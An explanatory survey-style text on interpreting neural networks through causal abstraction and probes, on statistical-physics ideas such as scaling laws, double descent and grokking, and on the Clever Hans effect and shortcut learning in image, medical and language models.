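Researchers often want to know which parts of a network matter and which algorithm it carries out. Causal abstraction makes the second question precise. As *Parasite Features* (2026) explains, it compares two causal models, the network and an algorithm the network might implement. Roughly, the two match if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

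A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1 could compute its answer in more than one way. It might work out "A or B" and "A and B", then output 1 if only the former is true. Or it might work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then output 1 if either is true. The two algorithms reach the same answers through different intermediate steps.

To test the "A or B" version, a researcher runs it on the inputs (0, 0) but replaces the value of "A or B" with its value for (1, 0). This changes "A or B" from 0 to 1 and leaves "A and B" at 0, so the algorithm's answer changes from 0 to 1. If the network works this way, copying the matching activity from its run on (1, 0) into its run on (0, 0) should change its answer too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

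In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on this kind of problem, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, two different algorithms each achieved perfect accuracy at several locations. Many smaller parts of the network could also do the whole task alone, and each had several valid interpretations.

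In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine a unique set of values for its parameters. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, you cannot identify either of them, however precisely you measure the sum. Méloux and colleagues took the term from statistics and concluded that current criteria do not make explanations of networks identifiable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem gets worse if researchers may use any formula, however complicated, to match a network's activity to an algorithm's steps. They proved that under fairly weak assumptions any network then matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with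 random weights, which cannot do the task.

Hewitt and Liang's largest probe had the same weakness, since a sufficiently powerful tool can supply the structure researchers hope to find in the network. Allowing only linear formulas avoids this problem but could miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. But they found that simpler formulas were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the formula may be informative.

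How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want to predict or control a network could accept several explanations if each one works. Those who want to understand it may need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree.

Two recent studies tested whether the problem extends beyond toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained language models from three families and tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical study would report. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analytic choices and found that the evidence for an explanation did not hold when those choices changed. The resulting circuits were not functionally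 interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same mechanism.

### What probes are still good for

A probe that detects harmful requests only has to be accurate on the inputs it will be used on. The model does not have to use the direction that the probe reads, just as a barometer can help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella even though moving its needle would not change the weather.

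Probes also show what information is available to another system. Ravichander and colleagues note that if developers plan to build a classifier on top of a model's activity, a probe can show what information that activity contains, however it got there.

They add that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. Elazar and colleagues likewise treat the probe as a first step, since a network cannot use information that its activity does not contain. But negative results need care because a probe can miss information that is present, as linear probes missed the board in the Othello model.

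Researchers now also combine probes with interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patched activity from a model's written-out reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly, and trained probes to recognise which activity would lead to success. Following Hewitt and Liang, it compared these probes with controls trained on shuffled labels, and all 50 probes did better than their controls.

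## Which ideas from statistical physics describe deep networks?

Researchers use probes and interventions to examine a network one part at a time, whereas statistical physicists usually describe a system as a whole. They describe a gas by its pressure and temperature, for example, without following any single molecule. Some of them expected that a network with millions of weights would also obey simple laws when viewed as a whole.

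Three ideas from statistical physics describe deep networks with varying success. Power laws describe how a network's loss falls as its size and training data grow, although nobody is sure why. Universality, the idea that most details of a system don't matter, holds for some details of a network but not others. Phase transitions occur in simplified networks, and physicists' calculations on such networks anticipated one famous discovery by almost thirty years. But many of the sudden jumps in performance reported in large language models depend on how the answers were scored.

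### A magnet near its critical temperature

A magnet weakens as it warms, and at a critical temperature its magnetisation vanishes. Physicists call this a phase transition, in which a small change in conditions moves the whole system into a different state. The transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, but a real magnet has so many atoms that the difference is too small to notice.

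Just below the critical temperature T<sub>c</sub>, a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down follows a power law:

$$M \propto (T_c - T)^{0.326}$$

Each time the distance to T<sub>c</sub> shrinks eightfold, the magnetisation M roughly halves. This holds whether the distance shrinks from 8 degrees to 1 or from 0.8 to 0.1. Such a relationship is a power law, which appears on a graph with logarithmic axes as a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

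Near the critical point, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour vanishes with the same exponent as the magnetisation of some magnets, although the two systems have little else in common. Physicists call this universality. The exponent depends on a few broad properties, such as the number of dimensions, and not on the chemistry. Physicists explain this with renormalisation, a procedure that repeatedly averages over small blocks of the system and tracks which features survive. Most details disappear, so systems that differ only in those details have the same exponents.

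### From learning curves to scaling laws

In the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and others used statistical mechanics to calculate how a learner's error should fall with the number of training examples. They predicted power laws with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the assumptions. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) compared these predictions with the performance of real networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team at Baidu trained networks on increasingly large portions of each dataset, using about 50 years of processor time.

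They found power laws in all four fields, as the physicists' theory predicted, but the exponents were smaller than predicted, between about 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, but about 225 times as much with 0.128, the exponent for translation when the networks grew along with the data.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended the measurements to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When only model size limited performance, loss fell in proportion to N<sup>−0.076</sup>, where N is the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports very similar laws from smaller experiments and claims to have found them first.

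Kaplan's formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss below the entropy of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the three terms. E is the loss of an ideal model, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the error from approximating that ideal with only N parameters, and the third comes from training for a limited time on a limited sample.

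Hoffmann's group at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28. The losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. Putting two of DeepMind's models into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | From limited size | From limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
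| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann's group built Chinchilla with a quarter as many parameters and trained it on nearly five times as much text, and it performed better. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the two models used about the same amount of compute.

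The exponent for size is 0.34 in this formula and 0.076 in Kaplan's, largely because this formula includes a floor and Kaplan's doesn't. If a model has a loss of 2.0, with 1.69 from the floor and 0.31 from its limited size, halving the 0.31 lowers the total by only about 8%. Fitting the total without a floor therefore gives a much smaller exponent.

The two groups also gave developers different advice. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this recommendation with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio from the formula:

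$$\frac{D}{N} \propto C^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

where C is the computing budget. If α and β are equal, the best ratio never changes. With 0.34 and 0.28, it roughly doubles when the budget grows a thousandfold.

These exponents are less certain than two decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the DeepMind data, fitted the same formula and obtained 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well overall. But when the formula was fitted to small runs, its forecasts for large ones got worse as the gap in computing power widened, so a scaling law is riskier to use outside the range it was fitted to.

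Few borrowed ideas have changed practice as much as scaling laws, which developers now use to decide how large a model to build. Researchers found these laws through measurement, though, and took from physics mainly the habit of looking for them.

### Why does loss follow a power law?

Simon and colleagues answer this question with "We still do not know". They compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which described planets and gases accurately long before anyone could derive them. Most candidate explanations trace the power law to the data.

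Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that it comes from the data's dimension. Photographs of a face contain many pixels but vary in only a few ways, such as pose and lighting, so they lie close to a surface with few dimensions inside the space of all possible pictures. Suppose a network divides a d-dimensional surface into N patches and fits a straight line or plane in each. The width of a patch is proportional to N<sup>−1/d</sup>. The fit's error grows with the square of the width, and the squared error with its fourth power:

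$$L - E \propto \left(N^{-1/d}\right)^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

Halving the reducible loss takes twice as many parameters in 4 dimensions and about a thousand times as many in 40. This is hard to test on language because Kaplan's exponent implies about 53 dimensions and Hoffmann's about 12, and there is no agreed way to count the dimensions of text.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², the frequencies of all the skills after the n-th add up to roughly a constant times 1/n. A network with room for ten times as many skills therefore has about a tenth of the remaining loss. If the frequencies follow a different power of k, the loss falls with a different exponent. Each skill may be learned suddenly, but the loss looks smooth when averaged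 over thousands of them.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines these two accounts using percolation theory, which physicists use to study how fluid seeps through porous rock. If you fill the squares of a huge grid at random, the filled squares first form separate clusters. When about 59% of the grid is full, a single cluster suddenly spans it. Near that point, the cluster sizes follow a power law. In the theory, separate clusters of data correspond to skills, and one dominant cluster corresponds to the surface with few dimensions. Both cases produce scaling laws. The tests used toy datasets generated by percolation, so they could confirm the reasoning but could not show that language has this structure.

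In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the network's output instead. A language model uses a function called softmax to convert its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. Physicists use the same formula for the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model has to spread its scores far apart. Their typical spread, b, acts as an inverse temperature.

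Once b is large, most of the remaining loss comes from near-ties, cases where the top two scores are close. Doubling b doubles every gap, which halves the share of near-ties and so halves the loss. But the slope of the loss shrinks even faster, as 1/b², and gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope:

$$L \propto \frac{1}{b}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{b^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \propto t^{1/3}, \qquad L \propto t^{-1/3}$$

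The loss above its floor falls as 1/t^(1/3), where t is training time weighted by the step size, so each halving of that excess loss takes eight times as much training. The exponent follows from softmax and cross-entropy loss, and the only requirement on the data is that the right probabilities be concentrated on a few tokens. The exponent stayed close to 1/3 when the researchers gave their toy model data with a power-law structure.

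Liu and colleagues then examined versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models saved at different points in training. After an early phase, the exponents were close to 1/3. In Pythia, the spread of the scores also grew at about the predicted rate, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling as before. The researchers attribute the later fall to changes in the direction of the weights, which their derivation doesn't cover. The theory applies only to an intermediate stage of training, when the model is already confident but still much less confident than the ideal model.

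They also see early signs of a 1/3 exponent in the 0.30 and 0.36 that Hestness and colleagues reported. These are weak support because they describe the share of wrong tokens in translation, not the loss of a language model. Simon and colleagues observe that the exponents for size, data and computing power do not look like simple fractions. Training time is a different variable, but when a model sees each piece of text once, more time also means more data. The two claims are therefore hard to reconcile unless other influences shift the measured exponents away from an underlying 1/3.

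Several of these causes could operate at once. Simon and colleagues propose that a successful theory should predict the exponents before anyone trains the model, and they judge that no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. Most current explanations started from a known curve, which makes it easy to find a mechanism that fits.

### Which exponents survive a change of architecture?

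In physics, two systems in the same universality class have the same exponents. Hestness and colleagues found something similar when they compared architectures for the same task. A better architecture lowered the error at every amount of data but did not change the exponent. The exponent did differ between tasks.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a language model also hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports similar exponents for ordinary language models and for diffusion models, which start from masked or scrambled text and restore it. But for the same compute budget, diffusion models did best with a smaller network and 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data.

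Bahri, in *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, a network is close to what it could achieve with infinite width or data, and random variation accounts for the remaining gap. The gap shrinks in inverse proportion to width or the amount of data, much as an average becomes more reliable with more measurements, and this exponent of 1 holds for many architectures and datasets. In the resolution-limited regime, the network lacks the size or the data to capture finer detail, and the exponent depends on how much detail there is. Large language models are probably closer to the resolution-limited regime, where exponents are less universal.

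People can also change an exponent by choosing the training data. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Ben Sorscher and others, who discarded the less useful training examples. They calculated that the error of a simple network could then fall faster than any power law, and they also beat the usual power law with modern image networks. Since removing examples had this effect, the law can't depend only on the architecture.

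Universality may extend beyond exponents. Simon and colleagues point to image generators with different architectures that produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. They also warn that how much different networks appear to converge on similar internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Physicists can usually say which properties put two systems in the same universality class. Nobody has identified those properties for networks, but they may include the architecture and the optimiser as well as the data.

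### The error peak that physicists found first

Physicists were solving simplified networks exactly while engineers were training the first practical ones. In a typical model, a "teacher" network with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network tries to learn the teacher's rule from these examples. The physicists let the number of weights and the number of examples go to infinity together, keeping their ratio fixed. They then calculated the student's average error using the replica method, which they had developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses.

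Around 1990, Manfred Opper and colleagues studied students that fit the labels with a linear formula, choosing the smallest weights when several choices fit equally well. If the teacher answers yes or no, the student's error is arccos(R)/π, where R measures how closely its weights line up with the teacher's:

$$R^2 = \frac{2r(1-r)}{\pi - 2r}\;\;(r<1), \qquad R^2 = \frac{2(r-1)}{\pi + 2r - 4}\;\;(r>1)$$

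| Examples per weight | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on new inputs (%) | 38 | 33 | 38 | 50 | 37 | 21 | 13 |

As training examples are added, the student first improves and then gets worse, until at one example per weight it does no better than chance. At that point only one set of weights fits every label exactly. Because the teacher's answers are not a linear function of the input, those weights have to be enormous, and they are useless on new inputs. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the student can use one with smaller values. Once there are more examples than weights, the student can't fit every label and has to average over them.

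In 2020, Marco Loog and colleagues traced the peak in test error back to 1989 work by François Vallet and others. Almost thirty years after that work, Belkin and colleagues named the pattern "double descent" in a paper that contradicted the textbook expectation that larger models overfit. Earlier work had varied the amount of data. Belkin and colleagues varied the size of the model and found the peak in the same place, where the model has just enough freedom to fit all the training data.

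Gabrié and colleagues describe newer calculations for networks with a layer of random, fixed weights. These calculations confirm that the peak comes from predictions that vary wildly with the choice of training examples, and that a suitable penalty on large weights removes it. The physicists had a definite curve decades in advance, so this case does well on the tests of timing and risk, but it does badly on influence because most people who trained networks never heard of the work.

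The same models contain true phase transitions. A single unit with adjustable weights can typically store random yes-or-no labels for up to two patterns per weight, and beyond that no setting of the weights works. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the limit is about 0.83 patterns per weight. In small two-layer networks called committee machines, Gabrié and colleagues report that the student's units all learn much the same thing, and the network does no better than a linear model, until the number of examples passes a critical value. The units then specialise, each copying a different unit of the teacher.

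### Signals at the edge of chaos

Physicists also found a transition in untrained networks, between shrinking small differences among inputs and amplifying them. Suppose two inputs differ slightly, and each layer multiplies the difference by 0.9. After 100 layers, less than 0.003% of it remains, and the network's outputs for the two inputs are nearly identical. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1 instead, a tiny difference grows nearly 14,000-fold, until the units saturate. During training, the gradients passed back through the layers vanish in the first case and explode in the second.

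In 2016, Ben Poole and colleagues calculated where the boundary between these ordered and chaotic phases lies for very wide networks. Its position depends on the spread of the random starting weights and biases. The theory implies that a network can have more layers and still train if it starts closer to the boundary, and Gabrié and colleagues report that later experiments confirmed this. In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues used a refined version of the theory to train networks with 10,000 layers without the normalisation steps that very deep networks usually need.

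Here the theory gave engineers a number they could use, and it worked for the reason the physicists had identified. But the theory describes wide networks with random weights, so it becomes less exact once training has changed those weights.

The thermodynamic limit, in which physicists treat a large number of particles as infinite, also carried over to deep learning. Simon and colleagues explain that an infinitely wide network can behave in two ways, depending on how its starting weights shrink as its width grows. Its internal representations barely change during training in the "lazy" regime, whereas it learns new ones in the "rich" regime. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to stay in the rich regime at any width. As a result, developers can find a good step size on a small model and use nearly the same one on a large model, which saves a lot of expensive trial and error.

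Training tends to end up at the boundary between stability and instability. For a loss of ½λθ², each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, its sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, and training doesn't diverge. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now explain why the curvature stays there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

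### Is grokking a phase transition?

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. In one experiment with division, the network answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but it needed close to a million to do as well on new ones. For most of that time, it seemed to have only memorised the answers. The researchers called the late improvement grokking.

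The jump in test accuracy during grokking resembles a liquid that stays liquid below its freezing point and then suddenly solidifies. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel derived this kind of transition mathematically for two-layer networks. Others explain grokking as a late move from the lazy regime, where the network fits the data with the representations it started with, to the rich regime, where it learns better ones.

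Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represented the numbers as waves and added them using trigonometric identities. This mechanism developed gradually while accuracy on new questions was still low. Accuracy jumped towards the end, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

Both findings can be right, because training can reach the best solution gradually even when that solution undergoes a phase transition. But a late jump in accuracy may have a different cause from the freezing of water. In these experiments, the delay before the jump also depends on choices such as the amount of training data and the size of the weight penalty.

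### Do language models acquire abilities suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They listed dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, and compared the jumps in ability to phase transitions.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) objected that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p<sup>10</sup>:

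| Chance of each token being right (%) | 50 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the whole answer being right (%) | 0.1 | 11 | 35 | 60 | 90 |

The first row rises steadily as models improve, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden gains largely became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. With a strict enough scoring rule, they could also create "emergent" abilities in image networks that had been improving smoothly.

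Harsh scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement in language models. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scores. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a brief stage in training when small language models quickly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Attention heads that copy earlier patterns formed at the same time, and the loss showed a visible bump. Harsh scoring can't explain that bump, because cross-entropy loss gives partial credit.

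A physicist would also want to know whether the jump becomes sharper in larger systems, as a real phase transition does. Comparing a few models of different sizes can't show this, because each model supplies only one point on the curve. Under the theory of separate skills, some abilities could instead arrive abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly, without any transition in the network as a whole.

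Someone who needs a correct sum cares about the exact score, so a jump in it matters even if the underlying progress is gradual. Schaeffer's argument mainly affects forecasting. If partial credit rises smoothly, developers may be able to predict an ability well before the exact score improves.

### Spin glasses and renormalisation

Two analogies with physics attracted attention because people claimed much more for them than the mathematics supported. In a spin glass, some pairs of atoms have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite ways, and no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. The energy landscape is therefore rugged, with a vast number of valleys. In 2015, Anna Choromanska and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argued that the loss of a deep network has a similar landscape. In a large spin glass of the kind they used, nearly all the valleys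 a search is likely to find are almost as deep as the deepest one. This would explain why gradient descent rarely gets stuck at a bad solution.

To reach the spin-glass formula, the researchers had to assume, among other things, that whether a unit is active doesn't depend on the network's input. In a real network it does, and without that dependence the network couldn't tell a cat from a dog. They acknowledged that the assumptions were unrealistic and posed removing them as an open problem.

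In 2018, Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared how networks train with how a spin glass settles. Networks with too few weights to fit the data behaved like glasses. Networks with plenty of weights, which are the ones people use, slowed down for a different reason. They ran into more and more flat directions, where moving hardly changes the loss. A related but more modest idea has held up better. Gabrié and colleagues cite experiments, inspired by the physics of random landscapes, in which the points where training might stall at a high loss were typically saddles, with a way down in some direction, rather than valleys.

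In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab published what they called an exact mapping between one form of renormalisation and deep learning. Both pass a description through successive stages, each of which keeps some features and drops others. The mapping concerned restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of network that learns to reproduce its data. They showed that such a network could carry out renormalisation, but not that training leads it to do so. Their result also did not cover the networks that now recognise images or write text.

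There is also reason to expect deep networks to differ from renormalisation in physics, which discards fine detail because physicists want to know about large-scale behaviour. A network keeps whatever lowers its loss, and that may well be a fine detail, such as the one character that changes the meaning of a line of code.

Physicists now use renormalisation more cautiously, as a technique for calculating learning curves. For certain weakly non-linear networks trained on power-law data, it can distinguish changes to the network that still matter when there is a great deal of data from those whose effects fade away. Even for these networks, the standard method needs substantial changes, because datasets lack the symmetry of a magnet, which looks the same from one place to the next. Physicists also have to replace the fixed exponent they normally assign to each quantity with a range.

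## Did the Clever Hans case anticipate how networks pass tests for the wrong reasons?

A scaling law can predict how low a network's error will fall, but not what rule the network will use to reach that error. Psychologists in Berlin had a similar problem in 1904 with Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

The Clever Hans investigation anticipated how networks pass tests for the wrong reasons. Image classifiers, medical networks and language models have all scored well by relying on cues nobody meant them to use. Researchers still expose this the way the psychologists who tested Hans did, by removing the suspected cue and testing again. The comparison is weaker on where the cues come from, because Hans took his from the person asking the question, while most networks pick theirs up from the data.

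### The horse and his questioners

Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, rewarded him with bread and carrots. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a closer investigation. His colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments and reported the results in his book *Clever Hans*.

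Pfungst ran some tests in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst also put large blinders on Hans and compared the horse's answers when it could see the questioner with its answers when it could not.

| Test | Correct with the cue | Correct without it |
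|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card (questioner knew the number or didn't) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers (questioner knew the total or didn't) | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Answering in large blinders (questioner in view or not) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

Hans needed to see someone who knew the answer. Discomfort from the blinders cannot explain why he failed, because he wore them in both conditions of the last test.

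Pfungst found Hans's cues by watching the questioners. They leaned forward slightly to see the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without realising it, and he stopped. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

Pfungst removed the suspected cue, kept everything else the same, and then supplied the cue without the right answer. The first step is easy to get wrong. In 108 earlier tests with smaller blinders, he was often unsure whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 24% right when he definitely could not see the questioner and 72% right in the 39 unclear cases. Counting the unclear cases as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would put the success rate without sight at about 53%, and Hans would seem to manage without visual signals.

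### Why training favours shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Developers usually make a test set by splitting one collection of data at random, so any accidental cue in the training set is also in the test set. A network that has learned a shortcut therefore passes the test, unlike an overfitted one, and fails only on data that differ in some systematic way, such as photographs taken somewhere else.

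Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to tell them apart by position rather than appearance, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions.

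A made-up example shows why training can favour such a rule. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels using two inputs. The background input is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The shape input is +0.2 for a cow and −0.2 for a camel, weaker because the animal fills only a small part of the picture. The network is a single unit with one weight for each input, both starting at zero, and it outputs "cow" when the weighted sum is positive. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand.

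Gradient descent changes each of these weights in proportion to its input, so the background weight grows five times as fast as the shape weight. By the time they reach 5 and 1, the network gives these answers:

| Picture | From the background | From the shape | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | Cow |
| Camel on sand | −5 | −0.2 | −5.2 | Camel |
| Cow on sand | −5 | 0.2 | −4.8 | Camel |

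Suppose a network is trained on photos in which cows always stand on grass and other animals never do. Shape and background are equally reliable cues, but shape is harder to pick up, so the network gives more weight to the background. More training increases both weights in the same proportion, so the network never learns to recognise a cow on sand. It still scores 100% on a test set that resembles its training data.

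A few exceptions only weakly correct a network's reliance on the background. If 5% of the animals stand on the other background, a network that uses the background alone can still reduce its loss from 1 bit per picture to 0.29. Learning the animals' shape can then reduce the loss by at most another 0.29 bits.

Researchers call networks' preference for easy cues simplicity bias. Belkin and colleagues suggested that a preference for smoother functions helps large models do well on new data. A similar preference can do harm when the simplest rule that fits the data relies on an irrelevant cue, such as grass in the background of a photo.

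### A copyright tag, a hospital and a word-matching rule

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers that did well on the same set of photographs. The researchers made heatmaps showing how much each part of a picture contributed to a classifier's answer. For one classifier, the heatmaps of some horse pictures highlighted a small source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. This classifier could no longer recognise the horse when the researchers cut out the tag, and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

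That classifier was not a deep network, although later accounts sometimes call it one. It used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image. The deep network in the comparison relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But it used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and the network used the plain blue padding around many aeroplane pictures as a cue. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

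Shortcuts matter more in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital system, with all of Mount Sinai's above all of the NIH's, gave 0.861.

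The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Within one hospital system, an X-ray's source is no help, so this drop suggests that the network had been using the source. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

Zech and colleagues then varied the cue directly. They built training sets with the same number of patients from each source and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

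| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the source became more informative, the network did better on familiar X-rays and worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is strong evidence of a shortcut. The researchers also trained a separate network to recognise the source, and it identified NIH X-rays with 99.95% accuracy. The study is often remembered for this result, which shows that the cue was available. The experiment with different pneumonia rates shows that the pneumonia networks used it.

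McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, predicted a shortcut before testing for it. The task, which Ravichander and colleagues also used later, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a network could get this right just because the second sentence reuses words from the first. The same shortcut would give the wrong answer if the second sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

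The standard training set contained 2,158 examples that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in only the first sentence, so a network could get those right by learning a second shortcut. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with thousands of sentence pairs for which word matching and two related rules fail. They tested four networks, including BERT, that had done well on the ordinary test. The networks mostly scored below 10% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

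A score that far below chance is more informative than one near 50%, because it means the networks were consistently following a wrong rule. BERT got none of the pairs right when the subject and object were swapped, although other research had found that it could tell subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

The most famous example of a shortcut may never have happened. In the usual story, the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the photographs with and without tanks were taken on different days. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story, which differ in basic details, and could not find a report of the original experiment. Geirhos and colleagues call it the "tank legend".

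### Shortcuts in newer models

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found that these effects are also widespread in models that learn from unlabelled pictures, even though such models cannot learn to associate grass with the label "cow". In medical and industrial examples, classifiers built on these models did significantly worse after plausible changes in the data. The researchers identify the models' inductive biases, the assumptions built into their design and training, as a primary source of the effects. Many developers now build classifiers on top of such models, and a shortcut in one model could affect every classifier that relies on it.

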